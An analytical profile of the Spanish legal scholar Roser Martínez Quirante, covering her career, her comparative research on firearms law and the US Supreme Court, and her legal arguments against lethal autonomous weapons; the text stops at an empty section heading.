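# Roser Martínez Quirante: career and work on firearms, public security and autonomous weapons

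## Education, university posts and public appointments

Roser Martínez Quirante is a legal scholar who teaches administrative law at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). She mainly studies weapons regulation. In a 2002 book she compared American and European firearms law, and since 2018 she has argued for a ban on weapons that select and kill people without a human decision, which campaigners call "killer robots".

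Administrative law governs what public authorities may do, how they must reach their decisions and how courts review them. It covers planning permission, professional licences, fines, the compulsory purchase of land and much of policing. Many of its hard cases concern administrative discretion, an authority's power to choose between several lawful courses of action, which courts can review only within limits. *La posesión de armas de caza en España* (Martínez Quirante, 2025) describes how this worked under Spain's 1981 weapons regulation. The head of the Guardia Civil, a national police force with military status, had discretion to grant or refuse licences for self-defence pistols, which usually went to jewellers, business owners and politicians. For small-game shotguns, the authority had to issue a permit to anyone who submitted the right papers.

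Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. People who want to restrict them usually demand meaningful human control, meaning that a person with enough information and time to judge should decide on each use of lethal force. Noel Sharkey explains in the foreword to *Towards a New AI Race* (2019), by Martínez Quirante and her UAB colleague Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez, that the demand is this specific because a looser one is easy to meet. A human "in the loop" may only have programmed the mission or pressed the button that starts it. Sharkey, who wrote as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics to which Martínez Quirante belongs, adds that the US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on such weapons promised "appropriate levels of human judgment"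 but never defined them.

Gun licences and military robots are related subjects for an administrative lawyer, because in both cases someone in authority has to permit armed force, limit it and answer for it. When software picks the target, it is hard to identify the official whose decision a court could review. Martínez Quirante's chapter in the 2019 book has "the new global administrative law" in its title.

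### The doctorate and Manuel Ballbé

Martínez Quirante received her law degree from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB) in 1992 and stayed there for her doctorate. The UAB research portal lists her thesis, *La intervención administrativa en el Derecho a llevar armas* (administrative intervention in the right to bear arms), supervised by Manuel Ballbé Mallol and dated 20 December 1999. The portal dates the doctorate 1 January 2000. Her law degree is also dated 1 January, so the day is probably a placeholder where only the year was recorded, and a doctorate in 2000 is consistent with the thesis date.

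In its profile of Martínez Quirante, ICRAC lists the university that awarded her doctorate as the "University of Barcelona (UAB)", which confuses two separate universities. The initials belong to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, and the thesis record confirms that she earned her doctorate there.

Ballbé, a professor at the UAB, worked on the history and law of public order. His best-known book, *Orden público y militarismo en la España constitucional*, covers Spain from its first constitution in 1812 to 1983 and traces how successive governments left the policing of civilians to soldiers or to forces under military discipline. It became a reference point in the debate on police reform after Franco. *Reforma policial y Constitución*, an article on a police bill of the 1980s, discusses the book in a section headed "an important contribution".

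He later widened the subject from the police to public administration as a whole. He argued that the first aim of an advanced state under the rule of law is to preserve people's lives and physical safety. In his view, most victims are injured through negligence, breaches of regulations and accidents rather than crime in the traditional sense, and officials could have prevented these injuries by supervising dangerous activities more closely. Whether "most victims" is accurate depends on who is counted, and the category is broad. The idea could also apply to firearms, with the authorities treating a gun kept at home as a hazard to license and inspect before anyone is hurt, as they would a boiler. Martínez Quirante's current course guide at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, *Regulation of Weapons and Explosives*, lists accidents and suicides before homicides among the deaths and injuries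 that administrative intervention should reduce.

Twenty years after Ballbé supervised Martínez-Quirante's thesis, she and Rodríguez-Álvarez thanked him as "our professor" in the first footnote of their introduction. They credited him with finding many of the works on which they based their arguments.

She also published with him, mostly on American law. A joint chapter from 2010 covers law and globalisation between the United States and Europe. A 2012 chapter, with Y. Cabedo as third author, blames the financial crisis on the deregulation of American administrative law. It examines two Supreme Court cases, *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007) and *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), on whether the federal government or the states had the power to control predatory mortgage lending. Sources disagree on who wrote the 2003 book *Soberanía dual y Constitución integradora*, on recent case law of the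 US Supreme Court. ICRAC lists it under her name alone, but the author note in her own 2019 book, which is the more reliable source, lists it as a joint work with Ballbé.

### Posts at the university

According to her profiles at ICRAC and at Revista IDEES, a Catalan journal, she has been a professor of administrative law since 2002. In December 2025 she signed her article on hunting weapons as *profesora titular*, a tenured post one step below *catedrático*, or full professor. Neither profile gives her Spanish title in 2002, so it is likely but not certain that she has had tenure since then.

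She does much of her teaching at the UAB's School of Prevention and Integral Safety and Security (EPSI), which trains people to manage risk. Its courses cover public and private security, emergencies, civil protection and accident prevention. By 2001, according to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *About the centre*, the degree counted as a qualification for workplace risk experts, security managers and private detectives. Combining these subjects in one degree is close to Ballbé's idea of security, whether or not he designed the curriculum.

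Sources disagree on when the school was founded. Both profiles date it to 2004 and describe her as teaching there from the start, and the 2019 author note calls her a founding member. However, the university archive's description of the school's records, *Fons de Escola de Prevenció i Seguretat Integral*, dates the school to the end of the 1990s, when it was part of the university's training foundation, the Fundació UAB Formació. Its first students graduated in 2001–02. The school applied to become an affiliated school of the university in October 2007, according to the *Autoinforme per a l'acreditació* (2015), a report it prepared for its accreditation. The Catalan government's gazette published the approval on 3 December 2009, and the four-year degree in its present form dates from the same academic year.

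None of this explains the 2004 date, which may mark her own arrival or a reorganisation that left few records. The difference slightly affects what "founding member" means in her case. If she was there when the school opened in the late 1990s, she was still finishing her thesis, whereas by 2004 the school already had graduates.

She has been academic secretary of her department (dates unavailable) and became coordinator of its "third cycle", the Spanish term for doctoral studies, in 2010. By 2019 she was coordinating the UAB's doctoral programme in Human Security and Global Law, which may be the same post under a more specific name. She has also supervised research on subjects other than weapons. *La intervención administrativa en la industria farmacéutica* (2022), a doctoral thesis she directed, applies the phrase "administrative intervention" to the drug industry, as she had applied it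 to guns in 1999.

ICRAC's profile of Martínez Quirante describes her as the UAB coordinator of a European Commission research group on prevention and security, and gives the codes SEP-210083049 and ERC-2013-SyG. The first has the form of a number that the Commission's system assigns to an application. The second is the label of a 2013 European Research Council call for proposals for "Synergy" grants, which are large grants to teams. The profile is the only evidence for the group and does not show whether the Council ever funded it, so it would be unwise to count this as a European project that she led.

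Her link with the University of Massachusetts Lowell has slightly better support, since it appears in both profiles. She coordinated a group there for teaching and research on security, on behalf of EPSI. Neither profile gives dates, and their wording is similar enough to suggest that both come from one text, so the second may add little to the first.

### The Expropriation Jury of Catalonia

Her main public appointment, to the Expropriation Jury of Catalonia, is unrelated to weapons. When a public authority in Catalonia takes private land, for example for a road or a school, it must pay the owner a fair price, the *justiprecio*. The Jury sets that price if the two sides cannot agree. It is a permanent administrative body of the Catalan government, outside the normal chain of command, and has no lay jurors despite its name.

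A Catalan law, *Ley 9/2005, de 7 de julio, del Jurado de Expropiación de Cataluña* (2005), published that August in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, sets out the procedure. Once the owner has rejected the authority's price, the authority has a month to send the file to the Jury. The two sides may then attend a conciliation session, where each explains its valuation and the members try to bring them to an agreement. If that fails or the parties decline to attend, the members fix the price themselves and give their reasons, normally within two months and at most within four. The price cannot be lower than the authority's offer or higher than the owner's asking price unless the Jury finds a material error in the valuations. The decision takes effect at once, although either side can challenge it in court.

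A president heads each territorial section of the Jury and breaks any tie. The other members include civil servants, valuation experts, a land registrar or notary, and someone from a chamber of commerce, a professional college or a business or property owners' association. The president was a judge until a reform of December 2002. Since then the post has gone to a jurist of standing who neither practises as a lawyer nor advises on property or planning, criteria that a university professor can meet.

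Martínez Quirante became president of the Girona section of the Expropriation Jury of Catalonia on 2 January 2010, according to the research portal of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. The 2019 author note gives her title as "President of the Expropriation Jury of Catalonia", which sounds like a higher office. The 2005 law provided for five sections (Barcelona, Girona, Lleida, Tarragona and Terres de l'Ebre), whose presidents take turns chairing the full Jury for a year each. The 2019 title may refer to such a turn, or it may be a shortened form of her title as section president.

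She had written about officials who weigh a citizen's request against the public interest, and the appointment in Girona gave her similar decisions to make. The body she chaired weighed an owner's claim against a public authority's and gave written reasons for its decisions, which a court could overturn.

### Posts in 2026

Recent documents confirm only her teaching post. She was *profesora titular* at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in December 2025, and the university lists her as contact lecturer for the 2026/27 weapons course, an optional fourth-year subject in the EPSI degree.

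It is unclear whether she still holds the presidency in Girona. The research portal gives a start date more than sixteen years ago and no end date, but the entry may be out of date. No source after 2019 confirms her role as doctoral coordinator. The European group and the Lowell partnership appear in undated profiles that refer to them in the past tense. The ICRAC profile must be fairly old, since its most recent listed publication is a newspaper article from October 2015 and it omits her 2018 book on autonomous weapons.

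Martínez Quirante, a professor of administrative law, was principal investigator on at least four projects that ran between April 2022 and 28 November 2025. They were funded through the grant rounds of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that seeks a treaty against autonomous weapons. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona portal that lists these projects also lists two books on energy from December 2025. She wrote one, on the international gas crisis, with three co-authors, and coordinated the other, on artificial intelligence and the energy transition.

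## Firearms, policing and the state's monopoly of force

In 2002, three years after finishing her thesis on the right to bear arms, Martínez Quirante published *Armas: ¿Libertad americana o prevención europea?* ("Weapons: American freedom or European prevention?") with the Barcelona publisher Ariel. The 398-page book has a prologue by Antonio Morales Villanueva, a Guardia Civil general. In it she compares two models of security and firmly favours the European one. In the individual-centred model (*individuocéntrico*), security rests on armed citizens, as at the founding of the United States. In the administration-centred model (*administratocéntrico*), which she finds in Europe, the state monopolises force and restricts private arms.

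### Catholic protection and Protestant self-defence

Martínez-Quirante's argument begins with the medieval Church. *The AI-Robots/microdrones that already rule our world*, a chapter of her 2019 book, restates it: the Catholic Church began to protect its believers in the tenth century, when there were no states to do so. It sheltered people who carried no weapons, founded military orders and proclaimed the Truce of God, which limited fighting. (Historians usually reserve that name for the ban on fighting on certain days, and call the protection of priests and peasants the Peace of God.) Absolutist states later copied these institutions in secular form, and liberal governments kept them. The French Declaration of 1789, for example, provides for a public force to guarantee everyone's rights.

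In her account, Protestantism had the opposite effect, because people who interpreted the Bible for themselves also expected to govern themselves and fight crime themselves. England had the *posse comitatus*, the inhabitants of a county whom the sheriff could summon to keep the peace. Following Ballbé, her thesis supervisor, she distinguishes the posse from an army because it answered to local officials and the ordinary courts. Colonists carried the tradition to America, where bearing arms was nearly a duty. The new country gave armed citizens a place in the state militia and the posse, and also had citizens judge cases as jurors. Britain meanwhile moved towards the European model, with a professional army and then, in the nineteenth century, a regular police force without guns.

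The religious argument is weak as a general explanation. Lutheran Sweden and Denmark also restrict private guns, and Protestant Britain came to have some of the strictest gun laws in Europe. Mexico and Guatemala, both historically Catholic, recognise a right to own guns in their constitutions. The argument does have some support in the English Bill of Rights of 1689, which allowed Protestant subjects, specifically, to have arms for their defence. But the frontier and the colonial militia, which she also discusses, explain more of the American case.

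The models are less distinct than their names suggest. The Czech Republic, an EU member, lets people carry a concealed pistol for self-defence if they pass an exam and background checks, and in 2021 it added armed self-defence to its charter of rights. Martínez-Quirante concedes in the 2019 chapter that the American army and police are now administration-centred, so the remaining difference is mostly in who else may be armed.

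Martínez Quirante also does not think a state monopoly of force is enough to make a state democratic. In nineteenth-century Spain, she writes, parliament and government could not control the budget or operations of the army and the militarised police, even in democratic periods. She calls this "military autonomy" and holds that a state must end it to be democratic.

### The Second Amendment

The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects the people's right to keep and bear arms, and gives the need for "a well regulated Militia" as the reason. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether every individual holds this right or only citizens serving in a state militia, in which case governments may restrict or even ban private guns. The book also covers a political argument for the right, that armed citizens check a tyrannical government much as one branch of government checks another.

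Martínez Quirante sided with those who deny an absolute individual right to bear arms. She argued that Americans had accepted restrictions even when individualism was at its height, and her main example is a Virginia statute of 1680 that forbade Black people, enslaved or free, to carry arms. This is weak evidence, because the statute is more than a century older than the Second Amendment, and a law that disarms one group shows only that legislators thought some people could lose the right, not that nobody held it individually.

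In 2002 her reading of the right as a collective one, tied to militias, was still close to that of most federal appeals courts. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), when it struck down Washington's handgun ban by five votes to four and held that individuals have a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010) applied that right to state and city laws. But the majority in *Heller* also wrote that the individual right is not absolute, as she had argued, and left in place rules such as the ban on guns for convicted felons.

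*New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) dealt more directly with her own field. New York issued handgun carry permits only to applicants who could show a special need, and officials judged whether it was sufficient. The Court ruled, six to three, that this discretion was unconstitutional. States may still require background checks and training, but they must issue the permit to anyone who qualifies. New York's carry permit used to resemble Spain's discretionary pistol licence of 1981, and now works more like the Spanish shotgun permit.

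*Bruen* also changed how judges test gun laws. A government must now show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition, so old statutes like the one from Virginia are now legal evidence. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court upheld a ban on guns for people under domestic-violence restraining orders and said the old law need not be an exact match. In June 2026 it was stricter with Hawaii, which had barred permit holders from taking guns into shops, restaurants and petrol stations without the owner's consent, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down Hawaii law restricting guns on private property* (2026). The justices ruled six to three that a colonial ban on hunting on private land could not justify the modern law, as Roll Call reported in *Supreme Court invalidates Hawaii gun possession law* (2026).

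A week earlier the Court had sided with a Texan who challenged the federal gun ban for drug users (Quinn, *Supreme Court sides with Texas man*, 2026). On 30 June it agreed to consider whether states and local governments may enact certain gun bans, according to Lucas's *Supreme Court to Decide Fate of State and Local Gun Bans* (2026). The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 9/8/2026* (2026) counts 56 firearms cases scheduled for discussion at the Court's 28 September conference.

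Eighteen years after *Heller*, the courts have rejected her view of the law, but her description of the American model is more accurate than it was in 2002. She was still teaching it in 2023/24, when the guide to her weapons course, the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *Regulación de armas y explosivos* (2023), assigned a 2019 reissue of the book and covered the Supreme Court's position under the heading of the individual-centred model.

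### Who may regulate: *Lopez* and *Printz*

The book also examines which level of government has the power to restrict guns, an issue that arises before any Second Amendment question. The Supreme Court decided two cases on this issue in the 1990s.

In 1992, Alfonso Lopez, a final-year high school student in San Antonio, took a revolver to school. Prosecutors charged him under a federal law against guns in school zones, which Congress had passed using its power to regulate commerce between the states. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law because carrying a gun near a school is not commerce. The Court had not struck down a federal law on that ground for almost sixty years. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), two sheriffs challenged the Brady Act, which ordered local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. The Court held that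 Congress may not require state officers to run a federal programme.

Martínez Quirante wrote that these rulings turned a centralising federalism into a dual one, in which the states and the federal government are each sovereign in their own sphere. She and her supervisor wrote a book on the subject, *Soberanía dual y constitución integradora* (Ballbé and Martínez, 2003). A library record lists Ballbé as its main author.

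The shift was real, but smaller for guns than she suggested. Congress passed the school-zone law again in 1996, adding a requirement that the gun must have moved in or affected interstate commerce. The FBI took over the background checks in 1998. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Court let Congress ban even home-grown marijuana under the commerce power. *Printz* has had a more lasting effect, and states now use it to refuse help with many kinds of federal policy. Litigants also still use the argument in *Lopez*. One of the seven new petitions that the Duke Center for Firearms Law listed in September 2026 was a general challenge, on commerce grounds, to the main federal list of people barred from having guns.

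For her, the practical problem is that states have no border controls, so guns cross from states with lax laws into neighbours with strict ones. She wanted either coordinated state programmes or a general policy from Congress, but *Lopez* and *Printz* made a congressional policy harder. Lobbying is another obstacle. In *El poder político de la Asociación Nacional del Rifle*, the Instituto Franklin, a Spanish centre for North American studies, attributes the government's inaction to the constant work of the National Rifle Association.

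She and Ballbé later took the comparison beyond guns. Martínez-Quirante has since cited their 2010 chapter on the citizen's right to information about risks and on the American tradition of keeping soldiers out of policing. The 2012 chapter returns to the division of power, this time over mortgages. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Court barred state regulators from supervising the mortgage subsidiaries of national banks. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), it let state attorneys general enforce their own lending laws against national banks in court. Limits on federal power had hindered gun regulation, but with mortgages federal power stopped states from protecting borrowers, so neither level of government is reliably the more cautious.

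### Guns and deaths

The administrative lawyer Blanca Lozano Cutanda reviewed the 2002 book enthusiastically. She called its data irrefutable and thought they showed a direct and automatic correlation between the individual right to own guns and rising violence. That claim is too strong, because American gun deaths fell from about 39,600 in 1993 to about 28,700 in 2000 while the right remained unchanged and millions of new guns were sold every year.

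The book's own argument is more careful, because it separates crime from violence. Martínez Quirante found that where the authorities restrict guns tightly, there may be more theft, but far fewer people die of it. The American criminologists Franklin Zimring and Gordon Hawkins had drawn the same distinction in *Crime Is Not the Problem* (1997), and it still looks right, because a burglar or a drunk with a gun is more likely to kill someone than one without.

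Martínez-Quirante's figure of some 30,000 US gun deaths a year, including suicides and accidents, was accurate in 2002, but by the time she repeated it in 2019 the number was close to 40,000. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted a record 48,830 in 2021 and 46,728 in 2023. The 2023 rate per head was more than a third higher than in 2000. More than half of these deaths are suicides, which is one reason she and many American researchers treat guns as a public health issue.

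Andrew Anglemyer and colleagues pooled more than a dozen observational studies in 2014 and found that people with access to a gun had about three times the odds of suicide and twice the odds of being a homicide victim. Some of that difference may arise because people who already feel threatened or desperate buy guns. RAND, an American research institute, reviews studies that try to isolate the effects of particular gun laws. In its 2024 edition, it gave its highest grade of evidence to the findings that safe-storage laws protecting children reduce gun deaths among the young, and that laws obliging officials to issue carry permits increase homicides. I think it is beyond reasonable doubt that access to guns increases the risk of suicide. It probably increases the risk of homicide too, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

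Martínez-Quirante wrote that arming wives had made the number of husbands killed equal to the number of wives killed, without saving any wives, which she called a "perverse equality". The numbers were roughly equal in 1976, when the US Bureau of Justice Statistics counted about 1,350 men and 1,600 women killed by their partners. By 1999 the figures were about 420 and 1,220, so the equality had gone before her book came out. Her claim that arming wives did not save them is better supported, since the studies that Anglemyer and colleagues pooled link a gun in the home to a higher risk of homicide for women in particular. Her figures on how many women own guns are less reliable. She puts American gun owners at 90 million men and 10 million women, whereas a 2017 Pew Research Center survey found that 39% of men and 22% of women owned a gun.

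### Police and prisons

Martínez Quirante thinks the state does not really save money by letting citizens protect themselves, even if it needs fewer police and officials at first. When a country keeps the right to bear arms and cuts back its police and social prevention programmes, crime rises, and the state has to grow again in its most repressive form, through courts and prisons. The poor lose most because their districts have more crime and, unlike rich ones, cannot hire private guards when the police fail.

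The contrast she describes exists. Christopher Lewis and Adaner Usmani showed in *The Injustice of Under-Policing in America* (2022) that the United States has unusually many prisoners per police officer compared with other rich countries. Her explanation is harder to accept, because Americans had the same gun rights in the half-century before the early 1970s, and the imprisonment rate stayed fairly level throughout that period. The rate then rose about fivefold, largely because legislators and prosecutors sent more people to prison for longer. The federal government also paid for thousands of extra police officers in the 1990s, while the prison population was still growing.

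### Hunting guns in Spain

Martínez Quirante considers Spain's gun law among the most restrictive in the world, yet she counted about three million guns in the country, most of them legal and most for hunting. Criminals use sawn-off shotguns in robberies. She also pointed to three massacres elsewhere in Europe: at a school in Dunblane, Scotland, in 1996, and at the town hall of Nanterre, France, and a school in Erfurt, Germany, in 2002. The killers, who left 17, 8 and 16 victims respectively, belonged to shooting clubs and used their sporting weapons. These cases complicate her defence of European prevention, as she acknowledges. She argues that a right to hunt or shoot for sport should not include having the gun to hand all year.

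She therefore proposed that hunters should not travel with their guns outside the season. During the closed months they might also have to leave the guns, or their essential parts, in an official armoury, or keep them disabled at home. The best evidence comes from the Israeli army, which in 2006 began requiring soldiers to leave their rifles on base when they went home for the weekend. Gad Lubin and colleagues (2010) found that suicides then fell by about 40%, with almost all of the drop at weekends. Spanish hunters differ from young conscripts, but her proposal would also work by limiting access to a usable gun.

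Spanish law has moved a little in her direction. A 2020 amendment to the arms regulation (BOE, 2020) requires firearms and ammunition to be stored safely, a much milder rule than handing them in. In February and March 2026 the interior ministry held a public consultation on a further reform, meant to prevent "arsenals" in private homes and stop front men from buying guns for criminal groups, according to El Cronista's *Sumarán dos requisitos obligatorios para la compra de armas en España* (2026).

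Martínez Quirante dates the Spanish state's monopoly of force to the nineteenth century, when carrying arms ceased to be a privilege of the nobility and became subject to official permission. This history needs more caution, because it describes the law and not how many Spaniards actually owned guns. Castillo Cañiz and Pubill Brugués (2025), in *Presentación*, their introduction to an issue of the history journal *Ayer*, call private gun ownership from the late nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century practically unexplored.

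The book also credits Spain with pushing European law towards stricter rules. European law influenced Spain's too. The preamble to the BOE's *Reglamento de Armas* (1993) cites the need to implement the 1991 European directive as one of its reasons. Martínez Quirante valued that directive because it stops any member state from adopting American-style gun laws, and she expected a long contest between the Americanisation of Europe and the Europeanisation of America. *Should Mexico Adopt Permissive Gun Policies* describes a similar debate in Mexico, over proposals to let people carry guns in cars and businesses that were put forward without much study of the effects of such rules abroad.

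### The Senate and the press

According to ICRAC, she appeared before a Spanish Senate commission to describe the law on arms and violence in Europe and the United States, with a view to a future reform in Spain. ICRAC doesn't give the date or the outcome. Nothing connects her evidence to the text of the 2020 amendment, the most obvious reform it could have influenced, and Spain had to implement a new 2017 European directive in any case.

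She was blunter in the press than in her books. In "Alegato contra las armas" ("A plea against weapons"), an interview in the Barcelona daily *La Vanguardia* on 7 December 2002, she rejected the idea that more guns make a society safer. She answered the slogan that people kill, not guns, by saying that the guns in people's hands do the killing and that people would not kill so easily without them. The weekly *AHORA* published her article "Armas en Estados Unidos: Sangre y Negocio" ("Weapons in the United States: blood and business") on 16 October 2015, two weeks after a gunman killed nine people at a college in Oregon.

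## From handguns to armed drones: how she came to autonomous weapons

Martínez-Quirante gave her fullest account of how guns lead to autonomous weapons in *The AI-Robots/microdrones that already rule our world*, her chapter in the 2019 book *Towards a New AI Race*. The chapter is hard to follow because the passages on guns and drones come near the end, after long discussions of human dignity, Facebook and military contracts, and because the English edition often prints "laws" where she means LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems). The underlying argument is fairly simple. She asks who may use force in a state, what makes them answerable, and what changes when a weapon can choose its own target.

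### A third model of force

In her 2002 comparison, force belongs either to the state or to armed citizens, and in both cases somebody is responsible for each shot. Martínez-Quirante now adds a *tertium genus* (third kind), a robotised army that answers to neither public authorities nor individuals. She argues that such weapons would be plainly illegal in Europe because only officials under public authority may use force, and she says the same of the American army and police.

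Her description of the third model fits a machine that has escaped control, such as a weapon that rebels, disobeys orders or develops a survival instinct. But an ordinary autonomous weapon has an owner and a commander, so it still belongs to the administration-centred model, at least until it kills the wrong person. She lists who might then be held responsible, including the funder, the programmer, the manufacturer and whoever switched it on, and fears that each could blame the machine's decision. She quotes a 2015 Human Rights Watch report on this problem. *Mind the Gap* found that prosecutors could probably convict only people who had deliberately used the robot to break the law. American victims could hardly ever sue, because the military and its contractors have immunity. Her third model could therefore arise without any rebellion, if officials kept the power to use force but no longer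 had to answer for it.

She wants states to go well beyond a treaty and punish the development of autonomous weapons for non-defensive purposes as conspiracy to commit genocide or selective killing. She cites as a precedent American antitrust law, which punishes firms that conspire to fix prices. The analogy is weak because price-fixers agree on the harmful act itself, whereas an engineer who writes target-recognition software may not intend either crime, and genocide requires an intent to destroy a group.

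### Self-governing armies and self-governing weapons

She then extends her point about military autonomy in nineteenth-century Spain, arguing that a state with self-governing weapons cannot be democratic either. The English edition omits the "not", so she appears to accept such a state, but she makes her meaning clear on the next page. She warns of a "technocratic coup" by civilians or soldiers.

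This argument uses "autonomy" in two senses, political and technical. Spain's army had officers with careers and political views, and it used force to get its way. A drone that circles until it finds a target has only technical autonomy.

The history does support a different worry, which is that coup plotters with autonomous weapons would need far fewer people, whether or not the machines had goals of their own. Her own examples elsewhere in the chapter support it. She notes that people have refused to press the button, that soldiers in First World War trenches kept unofficial truces, and that the Nazi gas chambers were a way to kill with as few witnesses as possible. A ruler who wants to turn an army on its own country needs thousands of people to go along with it. Spain's attempted coup of February 1981 failed largely because most senior commanders did not join.

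### Discretion and the "blank check"

Martínez Quirante's main legal argument concerns the discretion soldiers have under the laws of war. They must not attack people who are surrendering, use needlessly destructive force or kill civilians out of proportion to the military gain, but within those limits they often have several lawful choices, including not to attack. She treats this as administrative discretion, which the law gives to people because courts can review how they use it. If a machine holds the same power, she writes, the state has given it a "non-auditable blank check".

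She also argues that machines lack intuition, which she describes as fast, unconscious judgement that draws on experience and emotion. She suggests that lawmakers never listed it as a requirement because they assumed officials would be human. This is the weaker part of her case. She acknowledges that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman warns against always trusting intuition. The 1992 Spanish Supreme Court judgment she quotes also requires discretionary decisions to rest on proven facts, prior reports and a rational link to the purpose of the power. An officer who could say only that the target felt right would fail that test. The better reason to keep people in charge is that a court can ask them to explain their decisions.

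A German case from Afghanistan shows what such a review involves. In 2009 Colonel Georg Klein called in American jets against two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, and the bombs killed dozens of civilians. German prosecutors examined what Klein had known and closed the case because he had believed that only insurgents were there. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that the investigation had been adequate. The victims' relatives won no damages in the German courts, but investigators were able to test Klein's reasons for choosing the target. They could have asked him only why he had switched the software on if it had picked the tankers itself.

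American practice fits her argument less well. She relies on Supreme Court rulings that put the Bush administration's conduct abroad under judicial control, but the best known of these concerned prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010) and *Jaber v. United States* (2017), lower courts dismissed challenges to drone strikes, in large part because they considered targeting a political question. Courts therefore exercised little control over drone strikes even while people still chose the targets.

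Two American scholars whom she quotes, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, offer a way around her argument. They wrote in 2017 that government agencies may use machine learning, even to make rules, as long as officials can reject a result, change the algorithm's specifications or "pull the plug". They acknowledged that people may have no meaningful control over a system that works at high speed. This matters little in a benefits office, where a clerk can take a day to review a file, but it matters more on a ship, where the crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile.

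This defeats the broad claim that officials can never use software for discretionary decisions, but she partly accepts the point. Under Spain's Law 40/2015, an authority that delegates a power can take it back at any time, and she would allow autonomous weapons for clearly defensive purposes if people could revoke the machine's powers in the same way. Elsewhere in the chapter, she wants a ban even if machines achieved better results than soldiers. The two positions conflict, and the one that depends on revocation is easier to defend. It needs refining, because nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But the gunner has already chosen where the shell will land, so the power to revoke matters most while the weapon has yet to choose a target.

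She also objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of human dignity. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, because the law treated the passengers as objects. Following the philosopher Patrick Lin, she says that autonomous weapons would treat their victims the same way. But the ruling was not about machines, since a human minister would have given the order under that law. The court also distinguished innocent passengers from the attackers, whom the state may hold responsible for their own acts, so the ruling supports her argument better for civilians than for enemy fighters.

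### The "flight from administrative law"

Martínez Quirante developed the argument from discretion in a paper of her own, *La nueva huida del derecho administrativo a través de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2021). It came out in Mexico in *Digitalización de la guerra, lo humano, el arte y los espacios urbanos*, a collection edited by González López, Hernández Mar and Rozga Luter (2021). Spanish lawyers speak of a "flight from administrative law" when public bodies set up companies or use private contracts to escape the usual controls. She sees a new flight, this time from human decisions. She is mainly concerned with decisions where officials have a real choice and the result is irreversible, rather than routine ones where the rules dictate the answer.

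She sorts weapons by how much of the work a human still does, partly following Paul Scharre, an American military analyst. With the German Mantis air-defence system, software tracks the target but a commander authorises fire. The Phalanx gun on warships can fire by itself, but a supervisor can cancel the firing. An operator launches the Israeli Harpy drone and then has no contact with it. Weapons in her last category set and change their own goals while people only watch. She considers such weapons a threat to society's survival.

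She groups the Phalanx and the Harpy together as weapons whose discretionary use the law is not ready to regulate. Coglianese and Lehr's condition would separate them, because a crew can stop the Phalanx, if it has time, but not the Harpy. She also writes, wrongly, that the Harpy can identify people and decide whether they are combatants; it homes in on radar signals. She blames algorithms for tragic strikes in Yemen, Iraq and Pakistan, although human crews flew the American drones there and fired the missiles.

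Martínez Quirante wants human control over military decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels, with communication in both directions. A defender of autonomous weapons could object that the commander exercises discretion by deploying them and that the machine only carries out the decision. But a commander who releases a drone over a valley decides only where and when to use it, and doesn't choose whom it kills.

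She takes from Andrés Boix Palop, another Spanish administrative lawyer, the idea that an algorithm is in effect a regulation if it settles in advance how officials will act. The state should then publish it, keep it fixed and let people challenge it. She points out that a weapon that learns from new data cannot meet these conditions. They would be hard to meet even with a fixed algorithm, because an army that published its targeting rules would show the enemy how to evade them.

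She quotes at length from Aurelio Guaita, who wrote in 1960 that discretion still had its widest scope in military administration. He is an odd choice of source, because he was writing under Franco's dictatorship, when no elected body controlled the army, and his account is close to the military autonomy that she thinks a democracy must end.

### From 300 million guns to 300 million drones

Her argument about private citizens draws most directly on her gun research. In her 2002 book she wrote that a smaller weapon can be more dangerous because its owner can hide it and surprise the victim. A dagger has this advantage over a sword, and a handgun over a hunting rifle. In her 2019 chapter she applies the same reasoning to pocket drones. Her example is the 720X, a selfie drone sold to the public, which could become an autonomous weapon if someone added a gun and the software to use it.

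She argues that Americans could claim a constitutional right to such a drone for self-defence. She cites *Heller*, *McDonald* and the "castle doctrine", which in some circumstances lets people use deadly force against an intruder in their home without prosecution. People in other countries might then want armed drones too, if only to protect themselves from other drones. Instead of 300 million guns, the United States could have 300 million armed drones, which she calls individualised weapons of mass destruction. Unlike such a drone, a gun needs someone to pull the trigger, and that person is responsible for the shot.

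The number is not a forecast, because by her own figures about 100 million Americans own those guns, and each owner would have to replace three guns with three drones. "Mass destruction" also overstates what one pocket drone could do, though it could fit a swarm launched by a single person, a point she makes by quoting Peter Asaro, a fellow member of ICRAC. She weakens the term further by applying it to financial derivatives, data monopolies, lead and carbon dioxide. She says that inhaling carbon dioxide kills 500,000 Europeans a year, but estimates of that size are for air pollution, chiefly fine particles.

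Martínez Quirante was unfair to campaigners against autonomous weapons when she wrote in 2021 that they were concerned only with armies and had missed the danger from private owners. Campaigners had already screened *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film by the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, at the UN in Geneva. It shows unknown attackers killing students with palm-sized drones. Martínez Quirante's own contribution was the constitutional claim.

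### What American law already forbids

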